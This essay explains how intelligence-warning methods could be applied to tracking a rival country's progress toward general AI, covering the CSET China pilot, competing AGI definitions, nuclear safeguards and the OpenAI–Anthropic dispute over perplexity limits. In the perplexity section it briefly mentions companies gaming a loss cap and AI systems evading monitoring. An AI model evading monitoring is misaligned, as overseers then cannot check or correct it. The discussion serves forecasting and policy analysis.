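# Indicators and warning for general AI: why there is no standard watchlist and how analysts build one

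## What indicators and warning means

Indications and warning is the branch of intelligence that tries to warn a government that a rival is preparing to harm it. Analysts list in advance the steps the rival would probably take, look for evidence of those steps, and use what they find to judge what the rival is likely to do. American agencies built up the practice in the late 1940s. After Pearl Harbor they knew that a war could begin without a declaration, and long-range weapons had since cut the time a defender would have to react.

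Indicators and warning was originally designed with armies in mind. More recently, a few analysts have applied it to artificial intelligence (AI), and in particular to the chance that a rival country will build general AI, meaning AI that works across many tasks and in new situations with little guidance. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the fullest public attempt and focuses on China. How well the method works for AI depends on which parts of it require an opposing army.

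### Indicators, indications and lists

In *Anticipating Surprise*, Grabo (2002) distinguishes indicators from indications, which outsiders tend to treat as the same thing. An *indicator* is a step that an adversary should or may take in preparing for hostilities. Analysts write it down before anything has happened. An *indication* is information that the step is actually under way. For example, "calls up reservists" is an indicator, and a report that reservists in one border town got their papers on Tuesday is an indication. The book is a shortened public version of a textbook Grabo wrote for classified use in the early 1970s. She was an American intelligence analyst from 1942 to 1980 and a senior researcher for the government's Watch Committee, which judged whether hostile action was coming, for all of its 25 years.

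Almost anything can be an indication, including a photograph, a diplomatic note, a rumour, or the absence of something expected. The word is deliberately weaker than "proof". Analysts write that an event "may indicate" an attack when they are sure it happened but unsure what it means, and "if true, this indicates" when they doubt the report itself.

An indicator list, or watchlist, is a set of indicators that analysts maintain and check against incoming reports. US agencies began compiling lists on the Soviet Union in about 1948, and the early ones mostly treated the communist world as a single bloc. Special lists for Berlin, the Taiwan Strait and Southeast Asia multiplied during the 1950s, most of them informal working tools. The agencies later tried to merge these into coordinated lists and wrote separate ones for the Soviet Union and China. The lists also grew long. "Mobilisation of manpower",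 for example, is hard to look for, so compilers broke it into a dozen or more specific actions that somebody might observe.

Compilers drew the most basic indicators from logic and long precedent, since any country about to attack has to supply its forces, move or at least alert them, and issue the order. They made the items more specific by using what they knew about the particular rival. For example, if a country's law lets it recall reservists for no more than three months in peacetime, a longer call-up suggests that the government has secretly passed wartime decrees. The best source was having watched the rival prepare for an earlier attack. American analysts revised their Soviet lists after the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, and Grabo preferred to draw on crises that had ended in the use of force, because when a crisis ends without force, nobody can be sure which moves were real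 preparations.

For a time the agencies also sorted indicators into long-range, intermediate and short-range. Compilers dropped these time phases because preparation times varied too much in practice. Some of the Soviet units that entered Czechoslovakia in late August 1968 had mobilised and moved to the border in early May, while in Hungary in 1956 Soviet commanders made all their preparations in a few days. Compilers also dropped some very slow preparations altogether. For example, starting to build a large submarine fleet may well precede a war, but it happens so long before that its bearing on any particular war is doubtful.

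According to Grabo, even a major crisis involves only a small fraction of the actions on a full indicator list, and collectors will see a smaller fraction still. Many collectors put the list in the safe and never consulted it. "The mere ticking off of items on an indicator list has never produced warning," she writes. She thought the people who compiled the list gained the most from it, because they had to work out in detail how the rival would go to war. For daily use she put more faith in a plain chronology, which lists every possible indication by the date it happened rather than the date of the report. Actions that began in the same week then appear together, even if the reports arrived months apart.

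### Why warning is a judgment

One example is how Japanese intelligence followed a Soviet build-up in the Far East from December 1944. It had estimated that the Trans-Siberian Railway would have to concentrate on military shipments for at least 100 days before the Soviet Union could attack Japanese forces in Manchuria. Those 100 days of shipments were the indicator, and the trains the Japanese observed were the indications. By late July 1945 the trains carried almost entirely supplies and rear-service troops, from which the Japanese correctly inferred that the combat units were already in place. They concluded that an attack could come at any time after 1 August. It came around midnight on 8 August, and the army in Manchuria had no immediate warning of the hour.

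When Grabo insists that warning is a judgment, she means that someone has to infer a coming war from facts such as freight traffic. She compares these facts to testimony in court. A few facts can be enough to persuade a jury, but a large body of evidence may fail to if the witnesses disagree or the motive is unclear. Analysts also agree less as the questions become more useful. They will readily agree that heavy military activity on a border deserves attention. Fewer will agree that it is a mobilisation rather than an exercise, and fewer still that it means an attack, which is what a policymaker needs to know.

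Analysts disagree partly over how much to infer from fragments. Order-of-battle analysts, who keep the register of an enemy's units, normally accept that a unit has moved only when they can identify it. Warning analysts treat what they can see as a sample and assume that more is going on out of sight. Grabo reckons that the stricter standard delayed warning of the Chinese build-up by at least six weeks before China entered the Korean War in 1950. She spent her career on the warning side, and her cases tend to be ones where the bolder inference turned out right. Still, neither side should be complacent about a good record in quiet periods. She estimates that things are "pretty normal" about 95 per cent of the time, so an analyst with no current information could report calm every week and nearly always be correct.

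A warning is a judgment of probability, because nobody can prove in advance what other people will decide to do. It counts as a warning only if it reaches someone who can act. Policymakers often want more certainty. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War to argue that sorting warnings into "ambiguous" and "unambiguous" gives policymakers a false sense of security.

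### Capability, intention and time

Under an old military rule, intelligence should estimate an enemy's capabilities, not his intentions. Grabo accepts the rule for a field commander, who must prepare for whatever the opposing forces are able to try, but a government expects to hear what is going to happen. She also denies that capabilities are easier to estimate than intentions. In the 1950s, US intelligence greatly overestimated Soviet missile forces and underestimated Soviet ground forces, quite likely by a third or more.

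She judges intention in light of capability. States usually don't pay for a huge build-up of combat power unless they expect to use it, so an extraordinary build-up is often the best single evidence of intent. In the spring of 1944, German commanders could tell from the Allied build-up across the Channel that an invasion was coming, even without the plans.

This reasoning applies less well to AI. Intentions are often public. The Chinese government announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Beijing has an institute with general AI in its name. It is harder to establish from outside how far the work has got. A build-up also points less clearly to one purpose. Troops and ammunition massed on a border have few other uses, whereas a data centre can make money even if it never produces general AI.

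Warning analysts also divide their subject by time. *Strategic warning* is the judgment, possibly weeks or months ahead, that an attack is probable. *Tactical warning* is a commander's notice, from radar or troops at the front, that the attackers are already moving. In 1945 the Japanese had strategic warning but no tactical warning. Grabo found that evidence often gets worse as an attack approaches, although people tend to assume it gets better. The big deployments are over by then, and the last steps are small and easy to hide. She was most confident in judgments about whether a rival was preparing to attack at all, and least confident in predictions of the date.

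Analysts who apply this method to AI are borrowing from a field whose specialists do not use these terms consistently. Grabo concedes that strategic warning has no single accepted definition. Two decades later, Proctor (2023), in *(Re)defining Warning*, set out to reopen the debate over what US intelligence means by the word. A research monograph from the National Intelligence University (2024) found that writers and practitioners contradict one another on the basic terms and that the practice has no underlying theory. Two former intelligence officers, John Gentry and Joseph Gordon, think warning skills have also weakened. The Cipher Brief reports that they blame the loss of key posts, a decline in specialised training and too much attention to current events.

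### Watching a technology

A military build-up takes weeks or months, but a research programme takes years. Signs of a research programme are therefore similar to signs of building a submarine fleet, the kind of slow preparation that Cold War compilers removed from their lists because it was too remote to be useful. A list for a technology may have little else to include.

General AI also has no equivalent of the order to attack that sets forces moving in a war, because researchers may run an experiment and only find out afterwards what they have made. Hannas and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody knew how or where advanced AI would arrive, or whether it would come smoothly or in a jump, and that no clear line separated it from ordinary AI. Because there is no moment of decision or visible threshold to detect, tactical warning has no obvious counterpart for general AI.

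Grabo's analysts studied armies and the governments that commanded them. The starting list for the China pilot describes some 30 organisations, including the search company Baidu, the online retailer Alibaba and a number of universities, which do most things for commercial or scholarly reasons. Preparations for war include things that hardly ever happen in peacetime, such as a sudden drive to collect blood, but the pilot's possible indicators include bigger budgets, new buildings and specialists recruited from abroad, which are all routine in a growing technology firm. An analyst therefore has to know the baseline, the normal level of such activity, before interpreting a change in it. Much of the evidence on civilian work is in open sources, because researchers publish papers and companies advertise their achievements, whereas Grabo's analysts had to rely heavily on secret collection.

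These differences bear on whether "watchlist" is the right word. Hannas and colleagues call their version a "watchboard" and distinguish it from monitoring. A watchboard implies progress toward a defined end, while monitoring is largely "observation without expectation". Someone who counts Chinese AI papers every month is monitoring. If the same person counts papers on one topic because a surge there would mark a step towards a stated goal, they are using a watchlist. Monitoring can show that something has changed, but an analyst needs a defined end to say that a country has come closer to it. For a Cold War list, that end was the attack. Hannas and colleagues place their own project between the two, because they could name a target for forecasting but had no objective, unambiguous test of whether China had reached it.

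### General AI and the 2022 pilot

Hannas and colleagues use "general AI" to mean software that can function in novel circumstances with greater autonomy and effectiveness, whether or not it resembles human intelligence. The more familiar term is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which people usually define by comparison with human ability, for instance as the ability to learn any intellectual task that a human can, though definitions vary. They avoid this term where they can because they worry that comparing AI with humans will lead analysts to overlook powerful systems that do not think as people do. They also note that the usual Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, puts "general" before "artificial intelligence". *Compute* means the processing power used to train and run AI systems. The pilot's possible indicators include faster computing and new concentrations of computing resources.

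CSET, which provides policymakers with analysis of the security effects of new technology, published the pilot in July 2022. Its authors were Hannas, Chang, Daniel Chou and Brian Fleeger. They used open sources to identify who in China was working towards general AI and what steps they were taking, in mainstream machine learning, brain-inspired research and devices that link brains to computers. They then built a database and a prototype watchboard, which they hoped might grow into a system for tracking foreign technology in general. They worried about false alarms as well as surprise. They feared that Americans who took Chinese boasts at face value would back a crash programme and set off a needless arms race, much as the imagined "missile gap" had once done. They had to write the indicators themselves. They reported that lists existed for weapons of mass destruction and other technologies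 but not for general AI, because experts disagreed about the goal and there was no precedent to follow. They called their own lists a first attempt and invited experts to improve them.

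## Why no standard watchlist exists

Besides the disputed goal and the missing precedent, Hannas and colleagues named two more obstacles: nobody had a metric for progress, and general AI might come from several quite different kinds of research. The four obstacles make one another worse, because people who can't agree what general AI is won't agree how to measure progress towards it, and without an earlier case they can't check which measure would have worked. Some of these obstacles have eased since 2022, but the disagreement about the goal has not.

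### No agreed goal

In a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, Mark Gubrud gave an early definition of AGI as AI systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can stand in for human intelligence in almost any phase of industrial or military operations. *AGI*, a short briefing from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, quotes this definition alongside several later ones. An analyst who adopted Gubrud's definition would follow military exercises, staffing and procurement to see where a rival's armed forces and factories stop needing people.

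OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. An analyst using that definition would watch which jobs companies hand over to AI. Other definitions are based on economic results. METR's briefing mentions two, one requiring $100 billion in profits and the other 10 per cent growth in world output. The evidence for these would appear in company accounts and national statistics, but it would arrive late, because a firm has to build the AI, sell it and wait for customers to reorganise around it before growth figures change. An economic definition may suit a contract between two companies, but a government that waited for the growth figures would learn about the AI long after it existed.

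METR prefers to define general AI by ability, as AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, even on complicated projects lasting months. An analyst using this definition needs to test AI systems or find someone who has. A psychometric definition, such as the one Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025, splits intelligence into abilities like memory and reasoning and compares a system with a well-educated adult on each. An analyst using that definition would pay most attention to the abilities where AI is weakest. If AI were weakest at long-term memory, a few good papers on memory would matter more than a very large new data centre.

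Some people care less about human-level ability than about AI that does AI research, because such a system could speed up the development of its own successors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides up its compute, all of which happen inside the company. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, call the speed-up of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to sudden gains. They also think outsiders inferring it from indirect signs would do far worse than the laboratories. Defining general AI as AI that does AI research would therefore give the earliest warning, but it depends on the evidence that is hardest to get from abroad.

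The choice of definition also changes how urgent the problem looks. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Economic deployment accounts for some of that 69-year gap, but rewording alone can move the answers to a question about the same definition by 10 to 15 years. Better definitions would not produce agreement by themselves. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training in the same organisation still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

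Two founders of DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, define AGI differently. Shane Legg distinguishes "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, from "full AGI", which can do everything human minds have achieved, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he expected three to six years between them. Demis Hassabis reserves the term AGI for something close to Legg's full version. Marcus's *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* transcribes a January 2026 interview in which Hassabis said AGI must have all human cognitive capabilities, "and I mean all", including the ability to create a new theory of physics or a new genre of art, and the physical skill of an athlete. A system could therefore meet Legg's minimal standard years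 before it met Hassabis's.

The tests Legg and Hassabis propose are hard to use in intelligence work because both need the developer's help. Legg would run a system through a full set of ordinary cognitive tasks, then give teams of people months to search for weak points with access to every detail of it. Hassabis would train a model only on what was known in 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial Generative Intelligence may be on horizon in 5-10 years* reports. An analyst in Washington can't ask a laboratory in Beijing to hand over its best model for several months or to train a new one for the test.

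Forecasts that use the same definition of AGI also change quickly. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, Hassabis said in December 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away, suggested about 2030 in May 2026, and later that year expected it in two to three years. He conceded that he had chosen some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take the subject seriously. Analysts who use such statements as evidence have to allow for that motive.

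Other people say that AGI has already arrived. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists. Two months later, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business-school professor Ethan Mollick defined AGI more strictly, as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. This leaves out dealing with people and the physical world. On that narrow definition, he judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, though it still fell well behind people in important areas. If analysts had written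 a watchlist to Mollick's definition in 2022, nearly all of its indicators would now be met, while many on a list written to Hassabis's definition would not.

### No precedent

Governments do keep watchlists for nuclear weapons, which are the obvious comparison. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and physics limits the practical ways of making either and determines roughly how much is needed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, uses thresholds of 8 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to *Nu Tools* (2021), a study of how inspectors might use neutrino detectors. *Nuclear Security Applications of Antineutrino Detectors* (2009) quotes the agency's stated aim as the timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. The agency has defined both "timely" and "significant"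 with numbers, which no one can do for general AI.

The agency organises its knowledge in a reference work called the Physical Model, which describes what an observer might find for each process in the nuclear fuel cycle. This includes specially designed equipment, equipment with other uses, materials, training and research, and traces left in the environment. Each indicator is weak, medium or strong, depending on how specific it is to that process. For instance, equipment with almost no use except enriching uranium would be a strong indicator of enrichment, while a common industrial chemical would be a weak one. The agency's staff compare the model with what they learn about a state, including from open sources, and experts from member states help keep the model up to date.

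An analyst could copy the format for general AI but would have trouble grading the indicators. Calling an indicator specific to a process requires knowing what the process is and what else would produce the same sign. The chips that might be used to train a general AI are also used to rank advertisements and run chatbots. Most indicators on an AI list would start out graded weak or medium, and the analyst would have no completed case to show which ones deserved a higher grade.

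The nuclear record suggests that even a known path would not solve the problem. In July 1949 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have a bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest and most probably by mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. The Americans knew every step because they had built their own bomb four years earlier. They misjudged the pace partly because they could not see how far the Soviet programme had got, and partly because Soviet spies had obtained the American plutonium design, which saved time. A country that follows can move faster than the one that led, so analysts who assume the same pace will tend to predict its progress too late.

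But the known path did help the Americans after the bomb had gone off. Aircraft collected radioactive debris within days, scientists identified it, and President Truman announced the explosion on 23 September. The warning had failed, but there was no year-long dispute about whether the device was a bomb. With general AI, analysts could fail to predict its arrival and then disagree about whether it had arrived, which is roughly what happened after Huang's and Brockman's statements.

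Inspectors have had more recent surprises, too. *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019) recounts how Iraq's secret programme, North Korea's refusal of some inspections and doubts about South Africa's programme convinced the IAEA that its safeguards gave an incomplete picture. In the 1990s the agency introduced a new model agreement that strengthened its means of looking for undeclared material and activity. The paper argues that an undeclared reactor could still escape notice, though it is promoting a detector and so has some reason to stress the gaps. The safeguards experts interviewed for *Nu Tools* were less concerned and saw no need for new tools at ordinary power reactors, although the study notes documented cases of states misusing research reactors without being detected by the safeguards programme.

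So precedent helps less than Hannas and colleagues' complaint might suggest. Analysts can use it to learn what to look for, decide how much weight to give each sign, and recognise success. But it doesn't show how fast a rival is progressing, which a government needs to know if it wants timely warning.

### No agreed measure

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and agree on limits tied to it.

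A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and, at each point, gives a probability to every token that might come next. To score the model, a tester takes text that was kept out of its training, notes the probability *p* the model gave to each token that actually followed, and averages −ln *p* over the whole text. The result is the log-perplexity, or loss, and a lower value is better. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity. A log-perplexity of 0.99 is a perplexity of about 2.7, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens. A log-perplexity of 0.76 is a perplexity of about 2.1.

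Those are real values from OpenAI's models. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could reason usefully in steps. Pachocki reports that powerful abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and that a model at about 0.76 began to resolve open mathematical problems one after another. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. He proposes that developers commit not to cross an agreed limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a concrete milestone.

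Perplexity is attractive for a watchlist because it has stayed in use while other measures became obsolete. Pachocki notes that models had largely mastered the benchmarks of the GPT-2 era by the time of GPT-4, whereas OpenAI has tracked perplexity throughout. A single falling number is also much easier to brief than a long list of test scores. But he acknowledges four problems. Developers test on different data, and OpenAI's own figures come from its internal code. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It misses improvements made after the initial training. And because nobody knows how predictable text really is, the lowest possible perplexity is also unknown, so a tiny improvement near that limit might represent a large gain in ability.

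Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the disclosure, published Anthropic's own curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it makes a poor basis for a limit. Companies now train models in two stages, and loss reflects only the first, pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as coding and gets rewarded for success.

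Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan made the case with OpenAI's own models. Kaplan compared each model's loss with its score on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, an overall measure of ability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
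| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The models in the top three rows have almost the same loss but very different abilities. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores below o3, so a cap on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also differ in score, at 130, 133 and 140, despite nearly identical loss. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound.

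Kaplan's other objections, summarised in *OpenAI Proposes a "Speed Limit" for AI, Anthropic Responds* by the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), concern what companies would do under a limit. A company could, at almost no cost, alter its training so that the loss figure looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. Or it could keep pretraining under the cap and spend its money on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intended. He would track loss together with overall ability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

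Pachocki had already conceded the central point, and he proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". He and Kaplan therefore disagree less than the headlines suggested, and mainly about how far to rely on a single number. The evidence from 2023 to 2025 favors Kaplan. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because nearly all the progress came from what the company did after pretraining. An analyst relying on the loss curve, even with perfect access to it, would have reported a stall during a period of rapid progress. The loss fell steeply again from GPT-5.3 onwards, and the same analyst would have been right to report rapid progress.

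There are also practical problems. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki set no first limit and no date, and Microsoft's AI chief objected that the laboratories' scores are not directly comparable. This is a bigger problem for a foreign analyst than for the companies, which could agree on a shared test. An analyst can measure a Chinese model's loss on text of their own choosing if the developer publishes the pretrained weights, but must rely on the company's announcements if it keeps the model in-house.

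*general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that ordinary benchmarks can rank models but can't measure how much better one is than another, because a small increase in score may reflect a huge gain in ability or almost none. If so, a watchlist based on test scores could reliably show that a country was advancing, but not how far it still had to go. Grabo's Japanese analysts could count trains against a requirement of 100 days, but nobody has worked out what test score would amount to general AI.

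### More than one route

Each of the three kinds of research that the China pilot followed has different observable signs. Large-scale machine learning, for example, needs chips and electricity, while copying the brain needs microscopes and neuroscientists. A list that covers every path is long and dilutes the evidence for each, but a short list assumes that one path will succeed. The analysts who ran the pilot worried openly that they had missed something decisive in a provincial laboratory.

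That bet looks safer than it did, because the great gains in general ability since 2022 have come from large language models. A compiler starting now would be right to give them most of the space. But the main source of those gains has changed several times. For a while it was the size of the pretraining run, and then reinforcement learning took over. Compute has also proved a less reliable guide. Faisal reports Anthropic's disclosure that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, far below outside estimates, because methods had improved faster than raw computing had grown. If observers misjudged a much-studied American company by that much, estimates for a Chinese laboratory should have wide error bars.

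Some experts also doubt that current methods alone will lead to general AI. In February 2026 Hassabis listed continual learning, coherent long-term planning and consistency as the gaps, and expected the solution to combine today's models with the search techniques DeepMind developed for playing Go. An analyst compiling a watchlist could reasonably include a few entries for that kind of work and for the brain-inspired research that the pilot followed, but give them less weight than entries on current methods.

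### The "no fire alarm" argument

Even if analysts solved all of these problems and agreed on a goal, a measure and a route, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, would still expect them to fail to persuade anyone. His *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) begins with a 1960s experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had people fill in questionnaires while smoke drifted into the room. Of those who sat alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke, but only 10 per cent did when two actors in the room ignored it. People saw that the others looked calm and decided there was no emergency.

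Yudkowsky thinks a real fire alarm helps because it makes the danger common knowledge. Smoke is often better evidence of fire than an alarm is, but when the alarm rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, and nobody looks foolish for leaving. He argues that no event will do this for AGI. He expects there to be warning signs, but he also expects respectable people to keep disagreeing about them until the end.

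Yudkowsky also claims that even the people doing the work often can't tell whether a breakthrough is close. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939, Enrico Fermi thought a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was very unlikely, and in 1942 he oversaw one. Yudkowsky also describes asking a panel of AI experts to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He argues that experts who deny AGI is near usually have no model precise enough to predict what will come before it.

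He chose his examples to make the point, and one could list equally striking cases of inventions that experts wrongly thought were close. But his claim about foresight has held up. When OpenAI published its perplexity figures, Yudkowsky commented, as quoted by Mowshowitz, that "not one soul" had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. Pachocki says much the same about his own models, and OpenAI, which knew the curve best, found out what each model could do only after building it.

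Sarma and colleagues offer a natural reply to Yudkowsky's essay, although they don't address it. Defence planners prepare for crises without first agreeing on how likely each one is. They pick scenarios that are plausible, serious and demanding, and plan for those. Sarma and colleagues want AI policy to work the same way, with concrete triggers for reassessment. Two of their examples are AI that can finish software projects lasting several weeks on its own and AI systems that substantially automate more than half of AI research. They trust several imperfect signals together more than any definitive metric.

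This answers much of the argument. Yudkowsky shows that it is a mistake to wait for one unmistakable sign, and Grabo and Copple said much the same about warning of war. A watchlist also helps with the smoky room problem, in which people don't react because everyone around them looks calm. Its users write down what would worry them before it happens, when they don't yet have to risk looking foolish by reacting.

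It can't, however, bind them afterwards. A government that agreed in 2022 to treat some feat of AI as alarming may no longer find it alarming once a commercial product performs it every day. The people who set the trigger will have sound reasons to move it, since some triggers do turn out to be badly chosen. Yudkowsky's argument still holds on this social point. When the head of the world's leading chipmaker declared that AGI was here, people responded by arguing about definitions.

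### What has changed since 2022

Of the obstacles to a standard watchlist, the lack of metrics has eased the most. In 2022, Hannas and colleagues could still say that none existed. Four years later, OpenAI and Anthropic have both published loss curves, and outside organisations regularly test new models. But testers are struggling to keep up. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

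Better access has not removed the need for judgment either. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR assess from inside the company how far AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the company's own researchers were also very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic was cooperating with a friendly assessor, whereas an intelligence service studying a rival's laboratory would have less evidence and face the same ambiguity.

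The problem of precedent has eased a little. American laboratories have left a fairly full public record of how they got from GPT-3.5 to the models of late 2026. Analysts can use it much as compilers of Cold War watchlists used the invasion of Czechoslovakia, to see which preparations came before which results. The record does not yet include the arrival of general AI, and the Soviet bomb showed that a follower need not keep to the leader's timetable. Even so, it is much more than was available for the pilot.

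If anything, it has become harder to agree on what counts as general AI. In 2022 the question was mostly academic. Now companies have products to sell and records to claim, and serious people can disagree about whether the same model is AGI, almost AGI or nowhere near it. More data won't settle that disagreement, so whoever builds a watchlist has to choose a definition, explain the choice, and accept that other analysts will be watching for something else.

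## Step one: decide what the list is meant to detect

An analyst can choose a target without a theory of intelligence. The analyst only has to describe something a country might build, clearly enough that two people looking at the same evidence would usually agree on whether it exists. In 2022, Hannas and colleagues chose a name and three areas of research to watch, but they left the target so broad that hardly any evidence could count against it.

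### Choosing the name

Psychologists have long used "general intelligence" for a human trait, the common factor behind people's scores on different mental tests. Hannas and colleagues worry that "artificial general intelligence" therefore suggests an artificial human mind, with emotions, consciousness and morals that the software may not need. They prefer the word order of the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能, "general artificial intelligence"), because it implies only AI with a wide range. They found that this reading fits the hundreds of Chinese documents they examined that use the term, and that the version with the adjectives swapped is much rarer.

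But word order is weak evidence of what people want to build. Several organisations on the pilot's list describe their goal by comparison with humans. A research head at Alibaba wanted to bring a model to "a level close to human beings" on the way to general AI. Horizon Robotics, which makes chips for cars, advertised for researchers to help machines learn as efficiently as people do.

The Chinese term is also ambiguous. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) says translators render it as AGI, general AI or general-purpose AI, depending on context. China's five-year plan of March 2026, quoted in ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, calls for exploring pathways to general AI. The plan's next sentence uses the same word, *tongyong*, for the "general-purpose" large models that companies already sell. An analyst who counts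 mentions of the term has to read each one in context.

In the 2025 report, Hannas and colleagues still avoid the term AGI, but they now require general AI to match or surpass humans at most kinds of thinking, such as planning, reasoning and continual learning, across many different tasks. This is easier to test than their earlier definition, which required software that works in novel circumstances. But evidence that met the old definition may not meet the new one, so anyone who changes the definition partway through has to recheck the earlier entries.

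### From definitions to research areas

For the pilot, Hannas and colleagues borrowed three working definitions of intelligence: the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, the capacity to adapt with limited knowledge and resources, and efficient optimisation across domains. They consider these compatible, and they hoped to study Chinese research without favouring one technical approach. But they add to the third definition that a system that continuously depends on big data is not intelligent. Taken literally, that would exclude the large language models behind most of the progress since 2022.

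The definitions also require different evidence. An analyst who cares about range would test a system on many kinds of tasks. One who cares about adaptation would give it an unfamiliar task and very few examples, and one who cares about efficiency would also check how much data and compute it used.

From the technical literature, Hannas and colleagues then drew five theoretical routes to general AI, which they reduced to three areas to watch.

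| Route | Area watched in the pilot |
|---|---|
| Write algorithms that imitate intelligent human behaviour | Mainstream machine learning |
| Copy the structure of the brain and expect intelligence to follow | Brain-inspired AI |
| Run algorithms fast enough to repeat the work that evolution did | None of its own |
| Build something unlike human intelligence that still achieves a wide range of goals | None of its own |
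| Join people and machines through brain-computer interfaces | Brain-computer interfaces |

They chose these areas because most Chinese AI scientists accept the division and government documents have used it since 2016. The division is also practical because an analyst can find laboratories, budgets and papers under each heading. But two of the three areas start from the brain, and the route that leads most directly to systems unlike the human mind has no area of its own, even though they preferred "general AI" to "AGI" partly to avoid overlooking such systems.

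### The cost of a broad target

Suppose a Chinese laboratory trains a larger language model. An analyst using the pilot's target would record progress in mainstream machine learning. If the laboratory gave up on language models and hired neuroscientists, the analyst would record progress in brain-inspired AI. If a Chinese hospital put a chip in a patient's brain, the analyst would record that as progress too. These events shouldn't do much to raise the analyst's estimate of the chance that China is approaching general AI, because none of them could lower it.

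There is also no minimum standard for what counts as general AI. Hannas and colleagues allow that it might be less capable than people, and that advances might take forms nobody recognises as intelligence. An analyst could therefore never report that China had failed to build general AI, or say with confidence that it had succeeded.

The pilot had good reason to search so broadly. It set out to record who was doing what when nobody could be sure which route would work, and missing a programme would be worse than a wasted search. Breadth helps an analyst decide where to look and causes trouble only when the analyst has to interpret the findings. One way to avoid this is to follow all the plausible research but name a single capability as the target, and write down in advance what would reduce confidence that it is coming. For example, if Chinese laboratories doubled their spending for two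 years and their models still couldn't handle longer tasks, confidence should fall.

### How much weight the other routes deserve

The pilot's starting list has ten entries for each area, although Hannas and colleagues acknowledge that mainstream work gets most of the resources in China, as it does elsewhere. An equal split is fine for a directory, but in a watchlist it implies that an advance in brain implants matters as much as one in language models.

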